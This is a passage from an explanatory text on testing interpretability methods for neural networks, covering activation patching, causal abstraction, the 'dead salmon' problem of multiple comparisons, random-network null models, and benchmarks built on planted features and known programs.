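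Some of this repair comes from rescaling, without any other component taking over the head's work. Just before computing the logits, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a helpful head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the amplification is 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

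A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda are not too worried, because repair is usually incomplete. If the rest of the network compensates for 70% of a large contribution, the remaining 30% is still easy to see.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching one component can show that it matters without showing what it computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) sets out a method, causal abstraction, for testing a complete hypothesis about what the network computes. Researchers write down an algorithm, match each of its intermediate values with a place in the network, and then make the same swaps in both to see whether the results agree.

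Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a tiny case. A network receives two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It has two hidden units:

*h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q*

*h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q*

The network outputs "true" if *h₁ + h₂* is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

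In the proposed algorithm, *h₁* stores whether *p* is true, *h₂* stores whether *q* is true, and the output checks whether both are true. We can test this by running the network with *p* false and *q* true, but replacing *h₁* with its value from a run with *p* true and *q* false. If the network followed the algorithm, it would now answer "true", because both stored values are true. But it computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and answers "false".

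There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two places to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The algorithm predicts the result of 26 of them, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. It fails on the others because each unit also carries a little information about the other input, and the network can't get past 1 without it. The network always gives the right answer, but not in the way the algorithm describes. A single training step on a failed swap changed the weights only slightly and raised the accuracy to 100%.

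A score of 81.25% is only slightly better than the 75% a network would get by answering "false" after every swap, since the algorithm predicts "false" for 24 of the 32 swaps. Interchange accuracy, like probe accuracy, should be compared with a baseline.

Larger networks rarely keep one value in one unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the directions that make the swaps succeed as often as possible. The swaps are unlikely to succeed every time in a network trained on a complex task, so researchers treat their accuracy as a matter of degree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the approach to the language model Alpaca, notes that any claim about an algorithm holds only relative to a particular alignment. Swaps can also succeed because the alignment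 is flexible rather than because the network uses the algorithm, and some researchers have argued that a powerful enough non-linear alignment could match any algorithm to a network.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a learned direction can produce the right output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

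*h = (x, 0, x)*

*output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃*

Nothing reads the first unit. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal.

We now patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1. The reading along this direction is 3.54 in the first run and 0.71 in the second. Adding the difference along the direction changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network gives the same output for an input of 5, yet the third unit is still 1. The difference in readings came entirely from the first unit, which has no effect on the output. The patch changed the output because it also activated the second unit, which is normally dormant.

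Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above 100% it has reversed.

| Patch | Effect on the preference |
|---|---|
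| All hidden activations of one MLP layer | −8% |
| A learned direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after that layer | 123.6% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the entire MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half the preference for that answer. Such directions are easy to find because the layer compresses 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues considered the direction in the residual stream genuine, partly because it kept most of its effect in a comparable test (127.5%).

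Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output cut the patch's effect to 20% (patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5), so the test would wrongly reject this unit. They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A similar experiment on factual recall had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction might not work for any others.

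Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of coordinates. They also prefer their measure because several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts half the preference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone.

The two groups mostly agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. In Wu and colleagues' own search, interchange accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Their reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself. But it is still strange that changing one direction in the layer had a large effect when changing the whole layer had no effect of the same kind. If the layer passes on the order of the names, copying all its activations should normally transfer that order too. Comparing the effect of a learned direction with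 that of the whole component is therefore a useful check, although in principle the effects of two parts of the component could cancel out.

### States the network never reaches

Every activation in the toy network has the form (*x*, 0, *x*), so no input produces (3, 2, 1). But patching only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. An experiment is therefore not discredited just because it puts the network in an unnatural state.

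Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions can hardly avoid producing activations outside the network's natural range. Suppose that two neurons' natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Swapping values in this way eventually produces points outside almost any shape except a box lined up with the neurons. They also found that distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and patches along an average difference all moved activations away from their natural range in real models. Some published experiments have multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15.

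Grant and colleagues consider a departure harmless if it has no effect on the later layers. The state (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in a unit that the later layers don't use. A departure is misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave dormant, as (3, 2, 1) does. It may also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. How the edit works may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it matters to someone who claims that the network normally works this way.

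The same worry applies to causal abstraction. The failed swap in the two-input network created the state (0.45, 0.5), which no input produces, so the failure may be weak evidence of how the network treats real inputs. It still counts against the claim that *h₁* stores *p* and nothing else, because that claim implies that the swap should work.

Researchers can reduce the unnatural states that interventions cause. Grant and colleagues did so without lowering accuracy by adding a penalty for such states to an alignment search on a model with 7 billion weights. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that replacing activations with zeros is inherently unnatural and advises users to check how far their patched activations are from natural ones.

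### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a clean effect shows only that a component is causally relevant, not what it does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a finch's brain, its song breaks down immediately, which suggests that the region is essential for singing. But when they destroy the same region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other regions that receive signals from it, making the region seem more essential than it was. Self-repair in language models does the opposite, making a component seem less important than it is. In both cases, the change in behaviour depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

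Hu and colleagues want researchers who are identifying a component's role to state what operation it performs and predict what else should change. In GPT-2 Small, for example, if certain heads signal which position the name movers should avoid, restoring those heads should restore where the name movers attend, as well as the final answer. Zhang and Nanda saw this when they corrupted prompts by swapping names. Restoring both is better evidence about the heads' role than restoring the answer alone, because many kinds of edit could have changed the answer. Another method, path patching, restricts a patch to one connection, which shows whether a component acts on the output directly or through another component.

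Comparing several interventions can also show how components work together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to act. Hu and colleagues conclude that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment alone would have shown.

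### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues organise these limits using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Observations, on the lowest rung, support claims about association. Interventions, on the second, support claims about what an edit does to the output, usually on average over a set of prompts. Counterfactuals, on the top rung, concern a particular case. If a user has tricked a chatbot into giving harmful instructions, a counterfactual question is what change to the chatbot's activations would have made it refuse that prompt. Evidence on one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. Even an answer to the counterfactual question would cover only that prompt, unless researchers also had a model of how the mechanism works in other cases.

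They put necessity on the top rung because it concerns what the network would have done on a given input without the component. This is stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda's usage. One objection is that researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas they can't rerun a patient's illness without the treatment. If the question specifies the edit exactly, the second run answers it.

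However, the interesting questions rarely specify an edit. Suppose someone asks whether the chatbot would have refused if it hadn't interpreted the request as fiction. Several different edits might count as removing "fiction", and they could give different answers. The experimenter also has to decide whether to let later components compensate or to hold them fixed. Joshi and colleagues list the conditions under which patching gives the counterfactual answer as an open question.

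Even evidence of the right kind may fit more than one explanation. For example, if only one of two iron filings is magnetised, looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, if positive sentiment always appears with a particular topic, researchers need cases where one changes without the other to tell them apart.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as saying more than the method supported. In a typical case, researchers ran patching experiments and then wrote that a component "encodes" a concept or that they had found "the" circuit. Many researchers use such words loosely, and the count depends on how the team interpreted them. The count is therefore better evidence that readers could be misled than that the researchers misunderstood their own results.

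## What do the methods report when there is nothing to find?

James Chadwick secretly blocked the particles in Vienna and learned what the observers reported when there was nothing to see. Researchers can test an interpretability method in the same way by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. The best-known test of this kind comes from neuroscience and was done on a fish.

### The dead salmon

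Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. An fMRI scan is made up of small boxes called voxels, and the analysis checks each one for a change in signal when a photograph appears. In the salmon scan, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were classed as active, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

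The team counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one when there is no real effect. At that threshold, 8,064 tests should produce about 8 active voxels by chance. Nearby voxels share much of their noise, so false alarms tend to form clusters that look like brain regions. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds.

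The standard software already included these corrections, but researchers didn't always use them. In a journal article on the same experiment, Bennett and colleagues reported that 67 of the 260 fMRI studies they counted in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not corrected. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how people think about corrections in fMRI.

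### Testing 10,000 latents

The salmon's active voxels were false positives, or detections of something that isn't there. Stricter thresholds reduce false positives but increase false negatives, which are failures to detect something that is there. This trade-off is especially sharp for sparse autoencoders because they have so many latents to test.

Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 10,000 latents is more active on French texts than on English ones, and counts a p-value below 0.05 as a pass. If none of the latents has anything to do with French, about 500 will pass by chance. If instead 100 do respond to French, strongly enough that 98 of them pass, about 495 of the other 9,900 will pass too, so about 83% of the latents that pass will be false positives.

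The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole search to 5% or less.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th one with 0.05 × *k*/10,000. She then finds the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit, and the first *k* results all pass. If that *k* is 74, the cut-off is 0.05 × 74/10,000 = 0.00037.

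| Correction | Cut-off | Real latents found | Real latents missed | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 98 | 2 | 495 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.00037 | 70 | 30 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000005 | 32 | 68 | 0.05 |

A researcher choosing latents for further experiments can tolerate four false positives among 74 and would probably prefer Benjamini-Hochberg. There is more reason to use Bonferroni before announcing that one particular latent detects deception.

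Both corrections deal only with chance, so they can't remove a bias in the dataset, such as French texts that all come from a cookery website.

### A language model that has learned nothing

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for patterns of activation that correlated with whether the review was favourable. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, they found weak correlations that were significant at the 5% level. They expect a correction to remove these. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences left out of its training, which is harder to dismiss.

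Méloux and colleagues cite a 2018 study of saliency maps, the heat maps that show which parts of an image matter to a network. The study found that the maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights. Other teams had found that probes could recover information about sentences from random networks with surprisingly high accuracy.

These results suggest comparing a trained network with random ones, and not just with guessing. The test has four steps:

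1. Run the full analysis on the real network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make *B* copies of the network with the same architecture and new random weights.
3. Run the same analysis on each copy. If the researcher reported the best of 12 layers for the real network, this step must also take the best of 12.
4. Count how many copies score at least as well as the real network, add 1, and divide by *B* + 1.

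The result is a p-value. The 1 is there because the real network counts as one of the *B* + 1 networks in the ranking. If training made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). That is the smallest p-value the test can give, about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. If a French probe scores 94% on the real network and 3 out of 100 random networks do at least as well, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

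This limit is a problem when there are many latents. To get a p-value of 0.000005 for a single latent, as the Bonferroni correction requires in the example, a researcher would need 199,999 random networks. Recording only the strongest latent in each random network takes much less computation. If a latent in the real network is stronger than the strongest latent in each of 19 random networks, its p-value is 1/20, which already accounts for the search across latents.

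Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. These results don't show that the layers that failed the test lack the information. In the sentiment test, the trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, so the test may have missed a real difference.

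The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using activations from Pythia 160M. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before the first layer. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from those vectors alone. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end of the network, the probe did clearly better on the trained model, but much of what it found was already in the vectors for the names.

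### Autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with several random versions, including the model before training and versions with new random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones. As a further control, they gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

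A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

The latents were quite different, though. One latent from an untrained network was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and sports shoes. It was easy to label because it responded to a single word, regardless of its meaning. A latent from the trained network responded to discussion of economic development.

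Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, which is higher when a latent's activity is spread across more words. A latent active on one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not in the random ones. Trained models also had some latents that responded to many words and still matched their labels well. The usual average score hid this difference because a latent can score as well for detecting the word "trainers" as for detecting a subject.

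### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping the trained network and randomising part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. In a third, they let the directions move during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

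The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 latents active at a time. The probing column shows how well the single best latent predicts a concept, where guessing would score 50%. The editing column measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
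|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.64 |

Labels were also nearly as accurate when the directions stayed near random (0.88, against 0.90 with full training). The paper's conclusion that its baselines "match" full training is a little strong. Across three layers in two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. If training made no difference, only four or five of those 90 tests should have been significant at the 5% level. But the probing gaps were often small, so a good probing score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features. A dictionary with 73,728 latents is likely to include one that correlates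 with almost any concept, even if the dictionary's directions are random.

The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The 0.55 for fixed random directions is therefore close to failure. In a later layer of the same model, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the score was little use for comparing them.

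The version whose directions stay near their random starting points can still learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version did the best of the three in most comparisons, and what it learned may be part of the reason.

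### Finding an algorithm in random weights

A random network can appear to carry out an algorithm even when tested with interventions. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by making the same swaps in the algorithm and in the network. Researchers usually match the algorithm's values with straight directions in the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead allowed unrestricted non-linear alignments. They matched randomly initialised language models, with 100% interchange accuracy, to an algorithm for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John.

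They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough alignment can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly speaking, the alignment can then identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's values itself, and select a new activation that the later layers will turn into the right answer. A powerful probe can likewise compute the values it is supposed to find in the network.

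Linear alignments avoid this, but only by assuming that the network stores information along straight directions, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, but they did find that simpler alignments were enough for a perfect match as training went on. So high interchange accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how complex the alignment was and how well the same kind of alignment does on a random network.

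### Choosing what to randomise

A comparison of this kind is called a null model, and each null model leaves some things intact and destroys others.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input texts | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Some layers random | Word embeddings and any other layers left alone | Did these layers contribute anything? |
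| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Is there anything special about these neurons? |
| Labels shuffled | Network and activations | Could the method find a pattern this strong in meaningless labels? |

The choice of baseline matters because a result can beat one and fail against another. A part-of-speech probe on a BERT with random weights would easily beat a probe trained on shuffled labels, since the activations identify the words, and words are a good guide to parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address the related worry that the probe has memorised the words.

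Rotating the activations helps test claims about individual neurons. If ten random directions seem to have meanings as clear as those of ten neurons, the clarity is no reason to single out the neurons. Rotation can't expose a misleading linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated activations would find the same information.

Some of these tests, such as shuffling labels or rotating recorded activations, don't require running the network again, so a model's size doesn't justify leaving them out.

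### Tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised three strict tests of whether a proposed circuit carries out a behaviour. In one of their tasks, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should choose a number above 73. To run a circuit alone, they replace the signals on every connection outside it with signals from a similar prompt that lacks the constraint, such as one with the year 1901.

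- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the network does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter. The team adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new connections and measures the change. Removing a connection that belongs to the circuit should have a larger effect than this.

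Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests. The other four circuits had been discovered in trained models. The one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing software documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for the year task and for sentences about Mary and John failed all three. In two of the discovered circuits, the team could remove 20% of the connections with little effect.

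The null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit is good, so a circuit can pass simply because the test lacks the power to reject it. Suppose a circuit does better than the full model on only 30% of prompts. In a sample of ten, it would do better on about three, which is too close to five to reject equivalence. With 1,000 prompts, the test would easily reject it. The Bonferroni correction also makes the minimality test easier to pass. With 100 connections, it lowers the significance threshold for calling any one of them unnecessary from 0.05 to 0.0005.

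Shi and colleagues also propose tests that a circuit passes only by beating random circuits. Suppose a candidate circuit imitates the model better than 98 of 100 random circuits do. A circuit that beats only 90% of all random circuits would do that well about 0.2% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the candidate beats more than 90%. Beating 93 would be weak evidence, because a circuit at the 90% level would do that well about 21% of the time. The team reports that the discovered circuits are far from random, even though none of them passed all three strict tests.

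### When a pass counts as evidence

These cases fall under a general principle that the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo states in the blog post *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML*: a claim lacks support if little has been done to find its flaws. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. However well a claim fits the data, the fit is evidence for it only if the claim has passed a severe test.

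How severe a test is depends on the claim as well as the test. Scoring a latent's label is a reasonably severe test of whether the label describes the passages that activate the latent, because a wrong label would usually score badly. But it is a poor test of whether the network learned a concept in training, because random networks can score just as well. The Othello probes were a much better test of learning. Their error was many times higher on a random network, so a network that had learned nothing would almost certainly have failed.

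Mayo objects to some searches through data but not others. Police may compare a sample from a crime scene with a database of DNA profiles, and a match can still be strong evidence, because they know that somebody left the sample and that the matching procedure is reliable. Similarly, if edits have already shown that a network uses information about which language a text is in, searching thousands of latents for the ones that carry this information is fairly safe. Searching the same latents for anything that might pass as deception is riskier, since there may be no such latent, and a search through thousands can easily turn up one that seems to fit.

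### Is a random network really a dead salmon?

Unlike the salmon, which could not see the photographs, a random network does respond to its input. If "excellent" and "dreadful" have different random vectors, their activations will usually differ too, and a probe can use the difference to predict whether a review is favourable. The activations do carry this information, so the probe's result does not seem to be a false positive.

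Heap and colleagues take this objection seriously, and part of it is easy to show. Suppose an input *x* is a combination of a few active features *z*, so that *x = Dz*. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx = (WD)z*. The same few features are active, but along new directions, and a sparse autoencoder may be able to find them. The control with fresh random vectors also supports the objection. Scores fell almost to chance once words no longer had consistent vectors, so the method was not finding patterns in pure noise.

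So whether the result is false depends on the claim. A random network's activations can carry information about sentiment, but the network can't have learned to represent sentiment without training. It also fails Harding's use condition, since it performs no task for which it could use the information. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, offers a helpful comparison with lens flares, which can be useful for prediction although scientists usually treat them as a nuisance. A flare in a photograph gives information about where the sun was, but it isn't one of the objects in the scene.

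The objection also shows why failing to clearly beat a null model doesn't refute a claim about representation. A trained network might store the locations of cities in its word embeddings, pass them through its layers unchanged and use them to answer questions about geography. A test that randomises the layers but keeps the embeddings would show almost no advantage for the trained network, even though it uses the locations. Researchers would have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses them.

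Random networks make the most informative comparison when the property is hard to read off the input. Many words are a good guide to sentiment or part of speech by themselves, but no single move in an Othello game reveals the state of the board. A probe for the board state therefore has much less useful information to draw on in a random network, and a large gap in accuracy between the random and trained networks is much more likely to reflect something the trained network computes.

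## Do the methods find what is known to be there?

A network with random weights shows what a method outputs when there is nothing to find. In the opposite case, a positive control tests whether the method finds something researchers know is there. Chemists do this when they check a thermometer against a known melting point. Interpretability researchers can't do this with an ordinary language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

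*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers fully understand, as it ran three video games. Removing transistors one at a time showed that some were essential to only one game. In a brain, a similar result might have been taken as evidence of a region specialized for Donkey Kong. But each transistor does a simple, general job, and the games depend on different transistors. The methods gave plausible results but did not reveal how the chip works.

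Interpretability researchers have to build their own test systems whose internals are at least partly known, comparable to the 6502 microprocessor. These range from artificial activations to language models trained to keep a secret, and researchers usually know less about what the more realistic ones contain.

### Planted features

The simplest test uses artificial activations instead of activations from a real network. Researchers invent a set of directions and add a few of them together to make each activation. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these activations and check whether its dictionary contains the original directions.

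Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at once. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

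The team then made some directions much more common than others, as features seem to be in real networks. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the features, especially rare ones, which could well include a feature for something like deception.

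Recovery also depends on how many features are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that autoencoders generally fail to recover all the planted features unless the features are extremely sparse. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a different training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 planted features, but each activation combined only three of them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tried to make the artificial data more like a language model's. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged many of them in trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Some features tend to occur together, and most are rare. They gave the autoencoders only 4,096 latents because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

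They scored each latent as a detector of the planted feature it matched best. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and F1 combines the two into a score that is high only if both are. The best autoencoders had an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the right answers averaged 0.974, so the autoencoders failed to extract some of the information that was linearly available.

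Matching pursuit, the design with the best reconstruction, was poor at finding the features. When the team packed the features more tightly, matching pursuit got better at reconstruction but worse at finding the features, because it had learned to use the accidental overlaps between them.

In data like these, every feature is a straight direction because the researchers made it one. They also had to guess how many features to plant and how strongly to correlate them, since nobody can measure either in a real model.

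### Checking the scores

Planted features can also test the scores that researchers use on real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data and added a perfect one built from the planted features.

One score, spurious correlation removal, uses a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. The experimenter switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. The perfect autoencoder should have scored highest, but 11 of the 35 trained ones scored above it. A second score, targeted probe perturbation, had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with true recovery at its standard setting.

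Sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict a concept, did better. Its correlation with true recovery ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But it stopped distinguishing between good autoencoders. Nearly all of these were more than 99% accurate at predicting single features with up to 16 latents, although the average similarity between their directions and the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

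Chanin could not check the scores for latents' labels in this way, because a planted feature has no meaning for a label to describe.

### Networks built to run a known program

To test claims about mechanisms, researchers need a network that works in a known way. They can write a program and convert it into weights. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, does this conversion for transformers.

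Tracr turns a program into transformer weights without training. One such program reports what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. It marks each letter 1 if it is an *x* and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to that point. For "axbx", the marks are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the fractions are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr gives the marks and the fractions separate places in the residual stream. It sets the weights of an MLP to write the marks and those of an attention head to average them. Because we know what every component does, we know that a method is wrong if it reports that some other head does the averaging.

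The result is far tidier than a trained network, since the variables don't interfere with each other and the network does nothing else. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains networks to follow a known program. It assigns each of the program's variables to a component, makes the same swaps in the program and the network, and adjusts the weights until the outputs agree. The same kind of training repaired the network with two inputs and two hidden units. InterpBench also swaps the activations of unassigned components and penalises any change in the output, because otherwise the network could do part of the computation there. The weights come from training, as in an ordinary network, but ordinary training doesn't force each variable to stay in one component.

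In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network like this to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used several methods to rank its connections by importance and scored each ranking by its AUROC, here the chance that a connection in the planted circuit ranks above one outside it. The best method, a fast approximation to activation patching, scored 0.81. Random rankings scored 0.44, and patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28, although it directly measures the effect that the faster methods estimate.

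Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when several change together. The result comes from a single planted network, so it doesn't show how well patching works in general. On GPT-2 Small, exact patching got the best score for the same kind of sentence, though nobody has a complete answer key for that model.

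### Benchmarks on ordinary models

That score measures how well a circuit imitates the whole model. Let *m* be the model's preference for the right answer. The faithfulness of a circuit is:

*f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))*

Like the fraction restored in a patching experiment, *f* is 1 if the circuit recovers the model's whole preference and 0 if it recovers no more than the model with every component's activation replaced. MIB measures the average gap between *f* and 1 across circuits of many sizes, so 0 is a perfect score. Random circuits scored about 0.7, and the best methods scored below 0.1 on most tasks. A good score shows that the circuit can reproduce the preference, though a different circuit might reproduce it just as well.

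*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a competition held by the researchers who run the benchmark. Averaging several methods helped, as did dropping connections whose effect changed sign from sample to sample. No entry clearly won, and the easier tasks left little room for improvement. One entry matched or beat the best earlier methods on several tasks but did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where it scored 0.45 and an earlier method had scored 0.09 (lower is better).

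MIB's other half tests whether methods can locate a particular concept. If a method has found where a model stores a city's continent, copying that part of the activation for Tokyo into the activation for Paris should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answer about the language. The table shows how often swaps in Llama 3.1 had the expected result, averaged over layers. The last column is for the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

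| What the experimenter swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 53% | 47% | 47% | 35% |
| Selected neurons | 68% | 53% | 58% | 47% |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 64% | 50% | 55% | 38% |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75% | 58% | 63% | 54% |
| Directions found with an added non-linear step (2025 entry) | 84% | 70% | 72% | 53% |

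The autoencoder's latents did slightly worse than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it learns its directions from the correct results of swaps. The newest method did much better on cities. But Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods may learn the concept themselves instead of finding it in the model, and they want more controls.

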